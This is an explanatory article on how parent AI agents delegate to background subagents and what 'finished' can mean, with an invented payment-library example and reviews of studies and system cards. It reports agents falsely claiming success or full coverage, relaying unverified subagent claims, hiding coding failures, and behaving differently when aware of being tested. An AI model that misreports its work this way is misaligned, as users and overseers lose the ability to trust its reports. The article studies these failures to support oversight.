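# When a multi-agent AI task is finished: background subagents, completion signals and human oversight

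## How a parent agent hands work to background subagents

In a multi-agent AI task, a parent agent takes a request from a user, hands parts of it to other agents (subagents) and answers the user. In current coding tools, and in some voice assistants, subagents often run in the background, meaning they keep working while the parent agent does something else, talks with the user or ends its reply. The parent agent can therefore announce that a job is done while subagents are still working on parts of it. This can happen because of how these systems run a model, start a second one and pass messages between the two.

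### The loop around the model

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An agent is a language model together with ordinary software, called a harness, that lets it act. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of the tools. If the response is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is a harness by the definitions in the company's *Glossary*, and Claude is the model inside it.

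Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates the cycle with a small job in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the source file and the test file, followed by an edit and a second test run, which passes. It then tells the user in one sentence that the bug is fixed. Because that output contains no tool call, the harness has nothing to execute and the loop stops.

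A turn runs from an incoming message to a reply that calls no further tool, and that reply is the final response. Anthropic also uses "turn" for each single round trip between model and tools, and by that count the test repair took four. Bolin (2026) uses the longer sense in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent. The longer sense is more useful for asking when work has ended, because control returns to the user only at the end of such a turn. Bolin adds that the main product of a turn is often the code the agent has changed on the user's machine, which the closing message accompanies. That message may even be a question. The basic stopping rule checks only whether the reply calls a tool and does not compare the message with the state of the files.

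### One delegation, step by step

Everything the model has read during a session takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. A long test log or a search through fifty files fills that window with material the parent will never need again. Giving such a job to a subagent keeps that material out of the parent's window, and several subagents can work at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% in an internal research evaluation. It also reports that such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat, and cautions that most coding work splits into fewer independent parts than research does.

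A parent agent starts a subagent with an ordinary tool call. The parent's model writes a task description, and the harness sets up a second loop to work on it. If the subagent runs in the background, the harness immediately returns an identifier for it and the parent continues working. The voice assistant in *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) works the same way. The component that talks to the user submits a self-contained objective, immediately gets a task identifier and continues the conversation.

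The subagent then starts with its own context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, says this context contains a system prompt (standing instructions for that kind of subagent), the parent's task description and usually the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's status at startup. It does not include the conversation with the user or the files the parent has already read. Subagents do poor work when the task description is poor. When Anthropic's early research system gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Claude Code also offers a variant called a fork, which inherits the whole conversation so far.

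A Claude Code subagent has its own context, but it starts in the main conversation's working directory and edits the same files unless someone has configured an isolated copy of the repository for it.

From there the subagent runs the same loop as any agent, in which the model produces output, calls a tool, receives the result and produces its next output. If it reaches an action that needs the user's permission, Claude Code shows the request in the main session with the subagent's name. Subagents can also delegate to other subagents, an ability Claude Code gained in the week of 8 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026). By November, its documentation gave a default limit of three layers of subagents below the main conversation. In an interactive terminal session, a subagent that has started others waits for their results before it ends. By default, the harness does not start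 another subagent once 20 are running.

When the subagent's loop stops, its last message becomes its report, which is all the parent receives. The commands it ran, the files it read and the approaches it dropped stay in its separate record. Keeping this detail separate is the reason for delegating, but it also limits the parent's information about the work to what the report contains, unless the parent makes further tool calls to look.

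The harness then delivers the report to the parent using a completion notification, a message that a subagent it started has ended. In Claude Code, the notification contains the report and a label marking it as an automated event, so that the model does not mistake it for something the user typed. Other systems use these notifications for slow commands as well as for agents. *Sema Code* (2026) presents a coding engine that inserts a notification into the main agent's context as a "wake-up signal" when a background command finishes. There is always a gap between when the work ends and when the parent reads about it, and sometimes the gap is deliberate. For example, the Qwen voice system holds finished results while the user is speaking or a reply is in progress, and it combines results that arrive close together.

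If the parent has already ended its turn, the notification starts a new one. The loop runs as before, except that the incoming message comes from the harness instead of a person. The parent's model reads the report, may call more tools, and ends with another final response. One user request can therefore produce several final responses, spread over the time the subagents take to finish.

Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* distinguishes subagents from similar features by where the results go. A subagent reports to the conversation that started it. A background session, which the user starts separately, reports only to the user, and the members of an agent team can message each other directly. A background shell command is a single program running on the machine, with no second model.

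### Foreground and background

A foreground subagent blocks its parent. The tool call that started the subagent stays open until it ends and its report comes back as the result of that call. The parent's model produces nothing further until then, so a parent that uses only foreground subagents cannot end its turn while one of them is running. A background subagent leaves the parent free to continue, and its report arrives later by notification. The loop itself doesn't prevent the parent from ending its turn in the meantime, so the parent may give its final response before the subagent has finished.

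Parent agents at first waited for their subagents. Anthropic's research system of June 2025 ran subagents synchronously, so the lead agent started a set of them and paused until all of them had ended. Anthropic noted at the time that one slow search could hold up the whole system and that the lead agent could not redirect a subagent midway. Its engineers expected asynchronous running to allow more parallel work but make it harder to coordinate results, keep the state of the work consistent and handle errors. They also expected the gains to justify the added difficulty once models could take on longer tasks.

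Claude Code moved to background subagents in stages. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), published in April, recommends pressing Ctrl+B when a subagent is taking a while, which sends it to the background and frees the conversation. Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, the release notes for the version of 1 July 2026, announces that subagents now run in the background by default, after a gradual rollout to some users. Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), a digest of that week's changes, explains that Claude keeps working "instead of pausing the conversation to wait". At that point, Claude still ran a subagent in the foreground if it needed the result before continuing.

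That exception has since narrowed. By November 2026, fork mode, a setting that lets Claude start forks on its own initiative, was on by default. While it is on, Claude cannot wait for a subagent in interactive sessions on the user's machine. Users can restore the older behaviour by turning the setting off. According to Anthropic, Claude can still wait, on its own judgment or on request, when a program calls Claude Code without a person at the keyboard.

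*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with teams in which a lead delegates to workers. The comparison used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents must rebuild a program, given a working copy and its documentation but not its source code. With minimal instructions about delegating, teams whose lead waited for each worker took 3.5 times as long as the single agent, while teams whose lead kept working took 1.4 times as long. The teams produced better programs than the single agent, but those whose lead kept working scored about 6 points lower than those whose lead waited. In the runs that Samway and colleagues inspected, the lead had often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished.

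Under a second set of instructions, the lead had to collect every report before moving on. The gap in score closed, but most of the time advantage disappeared too. Teams that kept working took 3.1 times as long as the single agent, while teams that waited took 3.8 times as long. The instructions also changed how the lead planned and divided the work, so the lost speed is not due only to waiting. Still, a fair part of the time saved by running subagents in the background seems to come from not waiting for results that the lead turns out to need.

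Besides improving speed on benchmarks, running subagents in the background lets a person at a terminal ask a question, correct a misunderstanding or start on something else while they run. A voice assistant that waited for its subagents to finish would leave the user in silence.

### An invented example: the payment library

The case in the table is invented. A user asks a parent agent to move a code repository from an old payment library to a new one. The parent starts two background subagents, T to run the tests and C to remove the remaining calls to the old library, and C later starts its own subagent, C1. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that receive subagents' results while still working. It introduces the benchmark with a similar sequence, in which one subagent reports passing tests and another's cleanup then changes the code.

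| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The parent starts T and C in the background. |
| 3 | C starts C1. |
| 6 | T reports 240 of 240 tests passing. |
| 7 | The parent answers the user: "The upgrade is done and all tests pass." |
| 12 | C1 ends. |
| 14 | C ends, after editing nine files. |
| 15 | The parent reads C's completion notification and replies "Cleanup is finished too", without rerunning the tests. |
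| 20 | The user runs the tests, and two fail. |
| 30 | Repairs to both failures are complete. |
| 40 | The user accepts the work. |

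## What it can mean for a task to be finished

Someone could call the payment-library upgrade finished at minute 7, 15, 30 or 40 and have a reason each time. Five conditions cover these cases:

- Turn end: the parent has given a final response and has not begun another turn.
- Quiescence: no agent or command belonging to the task is running, and no message that could restart work is undelivered.
- Integration: the parent has read the result of every subagent it started and made the changes those results call for. A subagent that the parent has cancelled owes no result.
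- Task success: the final state of the work meets the requirements of the request.
- Acceptance: the responsible person has checked the work and decided to treat it as done.

A harness can in principle establish turn end and quiescence by tracking activity. A person or a model has to judge integration and success, because these depend on what the reports and the request mean. Acceptance is a decision that people can make well or badly.

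### Quiescence, formally

For a task at time t, let A(t) be the set of its agents that are running and K(t) the set of its commands that are running. Let M(t) be the set of messages already on their way to an agent, but not yet delivered, whose arrival could restart work. The task is quiescent at time t exactly when

A(t) = K(t) = M(t) = ∅.

A(t) includes the parent and subagents at every depth. An agent counts as running for its whole turn, even while it waits for a tool to finish or a person to answer.

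A definition of a finished task should cover commands that are still running, because they can change files and wake agents. According to Anthropic, a background subagent in Claude Code can end its turn while a command it started is still running, and the harness notifies the subagent when the command ends. Until then, a list of running agents could be empty.

Besides completion notifications, M(t) can include scheduled tasks that have come due and messages from other sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code puts both through the same checks as a typed prompt. M(t) can also include a correction that the user types while the parent is busy. If the correction is still queued when the turn ends, Anthropic says, the harness sends it automatically and the parent starts again at once.

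None of the sets includes messages the user has not yet written, so quiescence means only that the task will not restart by itself. A new prompt can still restart it. Distributed computing theorists call the corresponding state of a network of processes "termination" and have algorithms for detecting it.

In the payment-library example, the parent's turn ends at minute 7 while A contains C and C1. C1 leaves the set at minute 12 and C at minute 14. No agent or command is then running, but M contains C's completion notification, so the task is not quiescent. The notification starts a new turn, and when the parent replies at minute 15, all three sets are empty. This last turn took only a minute because the parent did so little with the report. Had it rerun the tests, it would have found two failures, and the repairs would have kept it busy well past minute 14.

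So the task is quiescent at minute 15, but the code is broken. Integration is also incomplete. The parent has read both reports, but C finished editing nine files after T ran the tests, so the parent should have run them again and did not. The user runs them at minute 20, and the task succeeds at minute 30, when both failures are repaired. If the parent makes those repairs at the user's request, the task leaves quiescence after minute 20 and returns to it at minute 30. The user accepts the work at minute 40.

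### How the conditions come apart

| Pair | The first holds without the second | The second holds without the first |
|---|---|---|
| Turn end, quiescence | Minute 7: the parent has replied and C is still running. | Impossible: a parent in mid-turn is a running agent. |
| Turn end, integration | Minute 7: C has yet to report. | The parent has dealt with every report and is still writing its reply. |
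| Turn end, task success | Minute 7: calls to the old library remain. | The last edit makes the code right, and the parent spends two more minutes rereading it. |
| Turn end, acceptance | Minute 7: the user has checked nothing. | The user tries the new code and accepts it while the parent is drafting a summary. |
| Quiescence, integration | Minute 15: nothing is running, and the parent has skipped the test run that C's edits call for. | The parent has dealt with every report, and a command that watches for file changes is still running. |
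| Quiescence, task success | Minute 15: nothing is running, and two tests would fail. | The code is right, and a redundant search is still running. |
| Quiescence, acceptance | Minute 15: nothing is running, and the user has yet to look. | The user accepts the work without knowing that a subagent is still running. |
| Integration, task success | The parent follows both reports faithfully, but both subagents misread the request. | The parent never reads a report that calls for a clearer comment, and the code meets the request anyway. |
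| Integration, acceptance | The parent has dealt with every report, and the user is on holiday. | The user accepts the work while one report is still unread. |
| Task success, acceptance | Minute 30: the code works, and the user has yet to decide. | The user accepts after a quick check that misses a bug. |

Quiescence guarantees that the parent's turn has ended. No other condition in the table guarantees another.

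A stopping rule guarantees even less, because it can be met when the task is unfinished or the result is wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes termination conditions an explicit part of a system's design and lists three common forms: a maximum number of rounds, convergence of the agents' answers to within a tolerance, and an outside trigger such as an exhausted budget. In one of the paper's forecasting set-ups, the agents stopped when their probability estimates agreed to within 0.05 or after three rounds. Agents can agree on a wrong forecast, and a budget can run out halfway through a job. A goal-based loop in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* likewise stops when it reaches either the goal or a maximum number of turns, so it can stop without succeeding.

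Claude Code offers that kind of loop through a command called /goal. The user states a condition, and after a turn, a small, fast model judges from the conversation whether the condition holds, does not hold yet or can never hold. The harness skips this check if a subagent or background command is still running when the turn ends, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. The suggested uses include migrating a module to a new programming interface until every call to it compiles and the tests pass, which is nearly the same as the payment-library request.

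With that goal set, the harness would skip the check at minute 7 and make it at minute 15. The judging model can't run commands or read files, so it would have to rely on the conversation, which includes T's 240 passing tests and C's report of a completed cleanup. It might well return "met" unless it took into account that the last edits came after the tests. A condition that required a full test run after the last edit would prevent this mistake.

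### Hard cases

A development server serves a web application to a programmer's browser while the programmer works on it, and it runs until someone stops it. If a user asks an agent to start one, the agent has succeeded once the server is running, but K stays non-empty until the server stops.

Claude Code treats such a server differently depending on whether a person is present. In an interactive session on the user's own machine, background commands have no time limit. They continue from turn to turn and normally stop when the user exits. When a program calls Claude Code with no person present, the harness stops a background command about five seconds after the final result, once its input has closed. It waits for background subagents because their results are part of the output. By default, if the idle wait reaches ten minutes, the harness stops the subagents and drops their partial results.

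That rule sorts work by type, which only roughly indicates whether a result matters. A two-minute test run can matter to the answer as much as any subagent's report, but if the agent runs it as a background command and replies before it finishes, the harness will stop it. Under the same rule, the harness will also shut down a server that the user wanted to keep running.

A scheduled loop has nothing running most of the time. Claude Code's /loop command reruns a prompt at intervals, for instance to check on a deployment, and between runs only a pending wakeup remains. Because the wakeup will restart work, it belongs in M, and a loop waiting for its next run is not quiescent. When Claude chooses its own intervals, it can end the loop by cancelling the pending wakeup once the task is complete. Otherwise, recurring tasks expire after seven days, with one last run. Anthropic describes this limit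 as a bound on forgotten loops, and it is unrelated to the loop's purpose. For a loop with no natural end, "finished" can describe only individual runs. Each check of the deployment can end and succeed, but the loop as a whole ends only when someone stops it or it expires.

A subagent that is waiting for permission is still in the middle of a turn, so it belongs to A and the task is not quiescent, even though the subagent looks idle. Its model is producing nothing, no command is running, and no answer is in transit because nobody has given one. A monitor that measured processor use and message traffic would detect no activity.

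The task can become quiescent if the subagent instead puts its question in its report and ends its turn. The parent can then pass the question to the user and end its own turn, leaving the question open. The work is waiting on the user in both cases, but approving a permission request lets the subagent carry out an action it has already chosen, perhaps hours earlier, whereas answering a question starts a new turn in which the parent can look at the files again before acting.

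Suppose next that two subagents race to answer the same question and one has reported. The other is still running, so the task is not quiescent, and the parent must either wait for it or cancel it. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of this choice in which several models answer the same problem, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Waiting for all of them is slow. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the slowest of three models took 370.6 seconds a round and the fastest took 5.8.

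But stopping at the first majority is risky. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two of three agents first answer 17, and after the agents exchange reasoning, two of three give the correct answer, 13. Their system, Aegean, waits until enough agents have given the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds, then cancels the agents still working. Across four benchmarks, it cut average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20 while keeping accuracy within 2.5% of the comparison systems'.

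Aegean's guarantee of quality depends on the assumption that an agent shown several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. The evidence for this is mixed. When a weaker model read the reasoning of a model that scored 70% on AIME problems, its score rose from 3% to 54.4%, a large gain but still short of the 70% the assumption requires.

Cancelling the slower agent brings the task closer to quiescence. On a mathematics problem, this loses only some unfinished reasoning, but a coding subagent may have changed only half the files it was supposed to. The parent then has to find out what the subagent did before anyone can call the work successful.

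A redundant search is a milder case. Claude Code's built-in search subagent, Explore, has no tools for writing or editing files, according to Anthropic, so its search can't damage them. If the parent has answered correctly and Explore is still searching, the task has succeeded but is not quiescent. Explore's report will start another turn, in which the parent could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Usually nobody knows yet that the answer is right, and the search looks redundant only in hindsight. If the parent has enough evidence to answer without the search, it should cancel the search. Otherwise, it should tell the user that the answer is provisional.

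### Work that should outlive the task

The server and the loop support the objection that quiescence is too strict. Software work often leaves things running on purpose, and people will soon ignore a definition that keeps a task open for as long as its successful result keeps running. The /goal command already has this problem, because any running background command postpones its check. A server left running would postpone the check at every turn.

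Anthropic has added check-ins for long waits. By default, the first comes after 30 minutes, the second an hour later, and the rest every two hours. An idle session gets at most three between the user's prompts. At each check-in, the harness sends Claude a list of the running work, with instructions to read its output, keep waiting if it is progressing, and fix or stop anything stuck. A healthy server is neither progressing towards an end nor stuck, so these instructions don't cover it.

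A better answer is to require the parent or the user to declare anything that is meant to outlive the task. Let D be the set of declared agents, commands and pending messages. The task is quiescent apart from D when A, K and M contain nothing outside D. For a server, the declaration can be one line in the final response, giving the server's address and how to stop it. For a loop, it should also give the interval and the end date.

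Declarations need limits. Otherwise, the parent could have declared C at minute 7 and counted the upgrade as quiescent while cleanup was still under way. A declared item should not be able to change the work the user is about to rely on, its results should not affect the answer, and someone should know how to stop it. C fails the first two tests. An ordinary development server passes all three once the user knows how to stop it.

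A task can be finished while a loop is still running if the loop only reports on a deployment. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in maintenance loop continues unfinished work from the conversation and looks after the current branch's pull request (a proposal to add code to a shared project), including failed checks and merge conflicts. While that loop can still edit the code the user asked for, the task is unfinished, however long the loop waits between runs.

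With these limits, the objection is much weaker. Declaring things still takes effort, but the harness can do much of that work because it already keeps a list of what is running.

### Which condition each decision needs

A user can read an answer as soon as the parent's turn ends, but acting on it is safer after integration. A user who knows which reports are outstanding can use the parts of the answer that don't depend on them before then. At minute 7, the parent's test count was accurate for the code T had tested, but its statement that the upgrade was done was false.

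Merging code adds it to the version that other people build on. A merge requires task success for the exact files going in, and every agent or command that can write to those files must have stopped before the final tests. A merge at minute 7 would have missed part of C's cleanup, and one at minute 15 would have brought in two failing tests. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, a guide to Claude Code's screen for background sessions, separates a session's status from that of its pull request. For a task that ends in a pull request, Anthropic directs users to the pull request's label, which turns green when the automated checks have passed and no review is blocking, and purple after the merge.

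Closing a ticket, the record of a job in a team's tracking system, signals to colleagues that no more work is needed, so the user has to accept the work first. At minute 30 the code worked, but the user had not yet decided whether to accept it.

A person who wants to stop supervising a task needs it to be quiescent, apart from anything declared as still running. The task does not need to have succeeded or been accepted. The person can leave a failed task over the weekend if it is quiescent, but a subagent that is still running may edit more files during that time or spend all of it waiting for permission.

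## Why a parent agent's final response is weak evidence of completion

At minute 7 of the payment-library upgrade, the user has one sentence to go on: "The upgrade is done and all tests pass." Inferring from this that the upgrade really is done takes five premises:

1. The parent is talking about the whole task, and not just its own turn or the part it has dealt with.
2. It knows the current state of every subagent.
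3. It reports what it knows faithfully.
4. Nothing still running can alter the result.
5. Its standard of success is the user's.

The upgrade might be done even if one of these conditions is false, because the parent can be right by luck. But its message is good evidence that the upgrade is done only if all five conditions hold, and none of them is safe to assume.

### Two parents, one message

Suppose two parent agents carry out the same upgrade for different users. In the first case, the cleanup ended at minute 4, the tests then passed on the cleaned-up code, and nothing is running by minute 7. In the second case, which is the one in the example, C and C1 are still removing calls to the old library at minute 7. Both parents send the same sentence at that point.

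Only the first user could safely merge the code, but neither user can tell which position they are in by rereading the message. A longer or more confident message wouldn't help if both parent agents would have written it. The evidence has to come from outside the message: whether the harness lists any running agents, whether the last test run came after the last edit, and whether the tests pass when someone runs them again.

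One could object that parents with subagents still running usually mention them, so a message that mentions none is a good sign. How good a sign depends on a ratio:

L = P(message | task finished) / P(message | task unfinished)

By Bayes' rule, reading the message multiplies the odds that the task is finished by L. In the thought experiment, both parents are certain to send the message, so L is 1 and the odds don't change. If parents with unfinished tasks never sent it, the message would prove that the task is finished. Researchers can measure where real agents fall between these extremes.

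### What the parent means and what it can know

Almost anything a parent agent writes at the end of a turn sounds like a report that the task is finished. At minute 15, the parent writes "Cleanup is finished too", which is true of C's job, but the user will probably think the whole upgrade is ready. Turns do sometimes end too soon. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to one of its current models, lists "A turn ends before the work is done" among the problems users may notice.

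The parent's information about its subagents depends on what the harness has put in its context. At minute 7, the parent had started C but had received no completion notification from it, which was reason enough to treat the cleanup as unfinished. Its context contained no such evidence about C1, because C had started that subagent and had not yet reported.

According to Anthropic, Claude in Claude Code waits for a background subagent's completion notification before reporting the subagent's results. If the user asks about progress first, Claude replies that the subagent is still running. A parent that follows this rule won't make up C's findings at minute 7, and it will correctly answer a user who asks whether the cleanup is finished. This makes the parent's reports more useful, at least for users who think to ask.

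The rule covers the results of a subagent that the parent knows is running. At minute 7, the parent had T's results and reported them, and it gave none for C. Its mistake was calling the whole upgrade done, which the rule doesn't clearly forbid. The rule also doesn't require Claude to mention C without being asked.

A notification also doesn't guarantee that the subagent completed its job. If a subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code marks its output as partial. If an error in the connection to the model ends a background subagent's run, the notification includes the error and the subagent's last output. Claude can then see the problem, but the user learns of it only if Claude reports it.

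Some work, such as a command that the subagent left running, can continue after the notification. Nested subagents can also keep working after it when a program calls Claude Code with no person present and fork mode has been turned off, because a subagent then doesn't wait for its own background subagents. C could finish and report while C1 was still editing files, so the parent could wait for C's notification, as the rule requires, and still announce too early that the cleanup was finished.

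### How often agents claim success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the state of the systems they worked on. The larger of its two datasets contains 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents change flights, arrange refunds and troubleshoot devices. The agents used models from eight families, and a program checked whether each run ended in the required state.

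Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (35.6%), the agent claimed in its last message to have done what the customer wanted. In another 753, it said it could not finish, handed the customer to a person or asked whether to proceed. The last messages in the other 361 were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by searching for telltale phrases, then checked 200 by hand and agreed with the automatic label in 91.5% of them.

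The rate of false success claims varied by model, from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. It also varied by task. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed airline and retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated user could check the state of the system independently. This is consistent with outside checks discouraging false claims, but Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain with such checks, so something else about its tasks could explain the difference.

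The second dataset comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate email, payment and other personal apps. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop, so the result doesn't depend on interpreting their wording. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The models are old and include GPT-4o, and Advani left out two agent designs that always record success.

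All these rates are shares of failed runs. Most tau2-bench runs succeeded, so false claims of success made up only about 6% of all runs, and an agent that claimed success was usually right. But that was mainly because the agents were good at the tasks. Even if every successful run had ended with a claim of success, L would be only 1/0.356, or about 2.8, and a claim would have raised the chance of success from 82% to 93%.

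Results are worse on longer, more tedious jobs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files in a scenario would fit in each model's context window. The researchers used the record of tool calls to see which files the agent or its subagents had opened. They applied a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if a single line unique to it had reached an agent.

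In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent missed at least one file entirely. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't disclose the gap in 213, and admitted that the review was incomplete in only 152. Even if the agent had claimed full coverage in all 366 complete runs, L would be only about 1.9, and only 47% of such claims would have been true.

That 47% shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. But agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, 58.2% compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file.

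Smyth and colleagues also ran an experiment on delegation, with 1,200 runs of six Claude and GPT models. They required the agents to use subagents in half the runs and prohibited it in the rest. Using subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the agent gave the user no indication of the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Some of those parents may have been repeating what their subagents told them. The researchers could see every file a subagent had opened, but a parent normally sees only the subagent's report. If a subagent skips a file and reports that it read them all, the parent may repeat the claim with no evidence that it is false. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

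These experiments measured what agents had done by the end of a run, so they don't show how often a parent replies while a subagent is still working. The closest evidence is Samway and colleagues' comparison, in which leads that didn't wait often ended the task before their workers finished.

### Checking the claim

Asking a second model to read the conversation doesn't help much. Advani asked five models to judge whether tau2-bench agents had succeeded. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Advani examined three of the judges more closely and found that they gave confident closing messages more credit regardless of the outcome. The model that judges Claude Code's /goal condition has a similar job, though Advani didn't test that feature.

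A simple statistical classifier trained on word frequencies did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and Advani recommends using it only to choose which runs a person should check.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier that can reject a run at the end, whatever the agent claims. In 229 retail runs, it rejected 83 of the 137 wrong outcomes. The system accepted a false claim of completion in 20.96% of runs, compared with the 57.21% it would have accepted without the verifier. The verifier also rejected 16 of the 92 correct outcomes, and 7 of 17 in a small airline trial. Agents got the task right about as often with the verifier (40.17% of runs) as in a minimal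 set-up without it (37.87%).

### What system cards report

System cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish about their models, increasingly cover false claims of completion. Anthropic's results seem to be improving. According to All Things How's summary of the card for Claude Opus 4.7, the model occasionally claimed to have completed a task that was only partly done. Smyth and colleagues report that the cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 score the models on "false completion claims". In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to make such claims.

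According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Coding Deception", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, includes one called "Blocker Deception". In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) cites a report by the news site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen points out that the headline doesn't identify the comparison model, so the report is weak evidence of a trend.

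False claims may still be common in some kinds of work even when a model improves on a company's own tests. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs. Those scenarios were demanding, but they involved long jobs with many files, which users are likely to delegate.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it made models more honest, system cards would understate how often they make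 false claims in ordinary use.

### Work still running and the user's standard

Even if a parent knows about every subagent and reports on them honestly, its message could be out of date a few minutes later. In the upgrade, C's later edits made "all tests pass" out of date. The parent could have known that C was running and assumed that C's edits were harmless, and a reader could not have told from the message whether the parent had checked that assumption.

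Even when everything has stopped, the parent may apply a different standard of completion from the user's. It divides the request into jobs and can easily treat the task as complete once every job has a report. *Dittany* (2026), which presents a method for repairing multi-agent applications, describes how agents can complete their assigned work while their combined outputs leave part of the request unresolved. If the user of the payment library also expected the parent to update the deployment settings, the new code could fail in use even if T and C both did their jobs perfectly.

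*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to classify failures in multi-agent systems, and identified 14 types from records of runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) reports that in a version of this work with more than 200 records from seven frameworks, 41.77% of the failures concerned the specification of the task or the agents' roles, 36.94% concerned coordination between agents, and 21.30% concerned verification. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the dataset later grew to 1,642 records, which were labelled by a language model.

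*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, attributes 6.2% of failures to premature termination, 12.4% to unawareness of the stopping conditions, and 9.1% to incorrect verification. It presents these figures as results from its own runs, but they appear to match those that Cemri and colleagues published for their larger dataset, so they are probably not independent confirmation. The 12.4% may also include runs that went on too long instead of stopping too soon, because the agent failed to recognise the end of the task.

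These are shares of failures in 2025 systems, so they can't show how often a current system stops early. The study concluded more broadly, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models alone would not remove all these failures. Some later work supports this conclusion. Smyth and colleagues found that more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews, although Anthropic's own tests show improvement between models.

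*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to teams whose agents keep their information private. Two of its failure types are relevant here: filing a result while a request to another agent is outstanding, and delegating work without integrating what comes back. Both occur whether or not the agents share a workspace. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because some failures arise only from how the components interact. The two failing tests at minute 20 could be such a failure, since T and C may each have followed their instructions exactly.

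### Four causes of a premature "done"

The simplest reason is ambiguous wording. The parent's "I'm done" refers to its turn or one of the jobs, but the user takes it to mean the whole task. Background subagents make this worse because the parent can be done while half the work is still under way.

Missing information is the cause that running subagents in the background worsens most, because the parent may write its final response before a subagent's report exists. A more honest or more careful model can't supply facts it hasn't received, but it can tell the user which results are outstanding. Someone with access to the parent's record can often recognise this cause by checking whether the subagent's notification had arrived when the parent replied.

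An overconfident parent has the information it needs, or could easily get it, but wrongly concludes that the work succeeded. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested models controlling a simulated robot and compared each model's belief that it had succeeded with the simulation's actual state. Every model that failed any trials overestimated its success, and DeepSeek V3.1 believed it had succeeded in all of them. Advani found something similar in Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to explain in its written reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

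Even a single agent can be overconfident and misjudge a file it has just edited, but parallel work gives a parent agent more to misjudge. At minute 15, the parent had all the information it needed to notice that the tests ran before the edits.

Training may also reward a model for appearing to have finished, and Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A grader may score a convincing summary higher than an honest account of partial work, which teaches the model to write convincing summaries. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does the work it reports, so it never learns to put doing the work ahead of claiming to have done it. The problem would appear only later, on jobs where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it is done.

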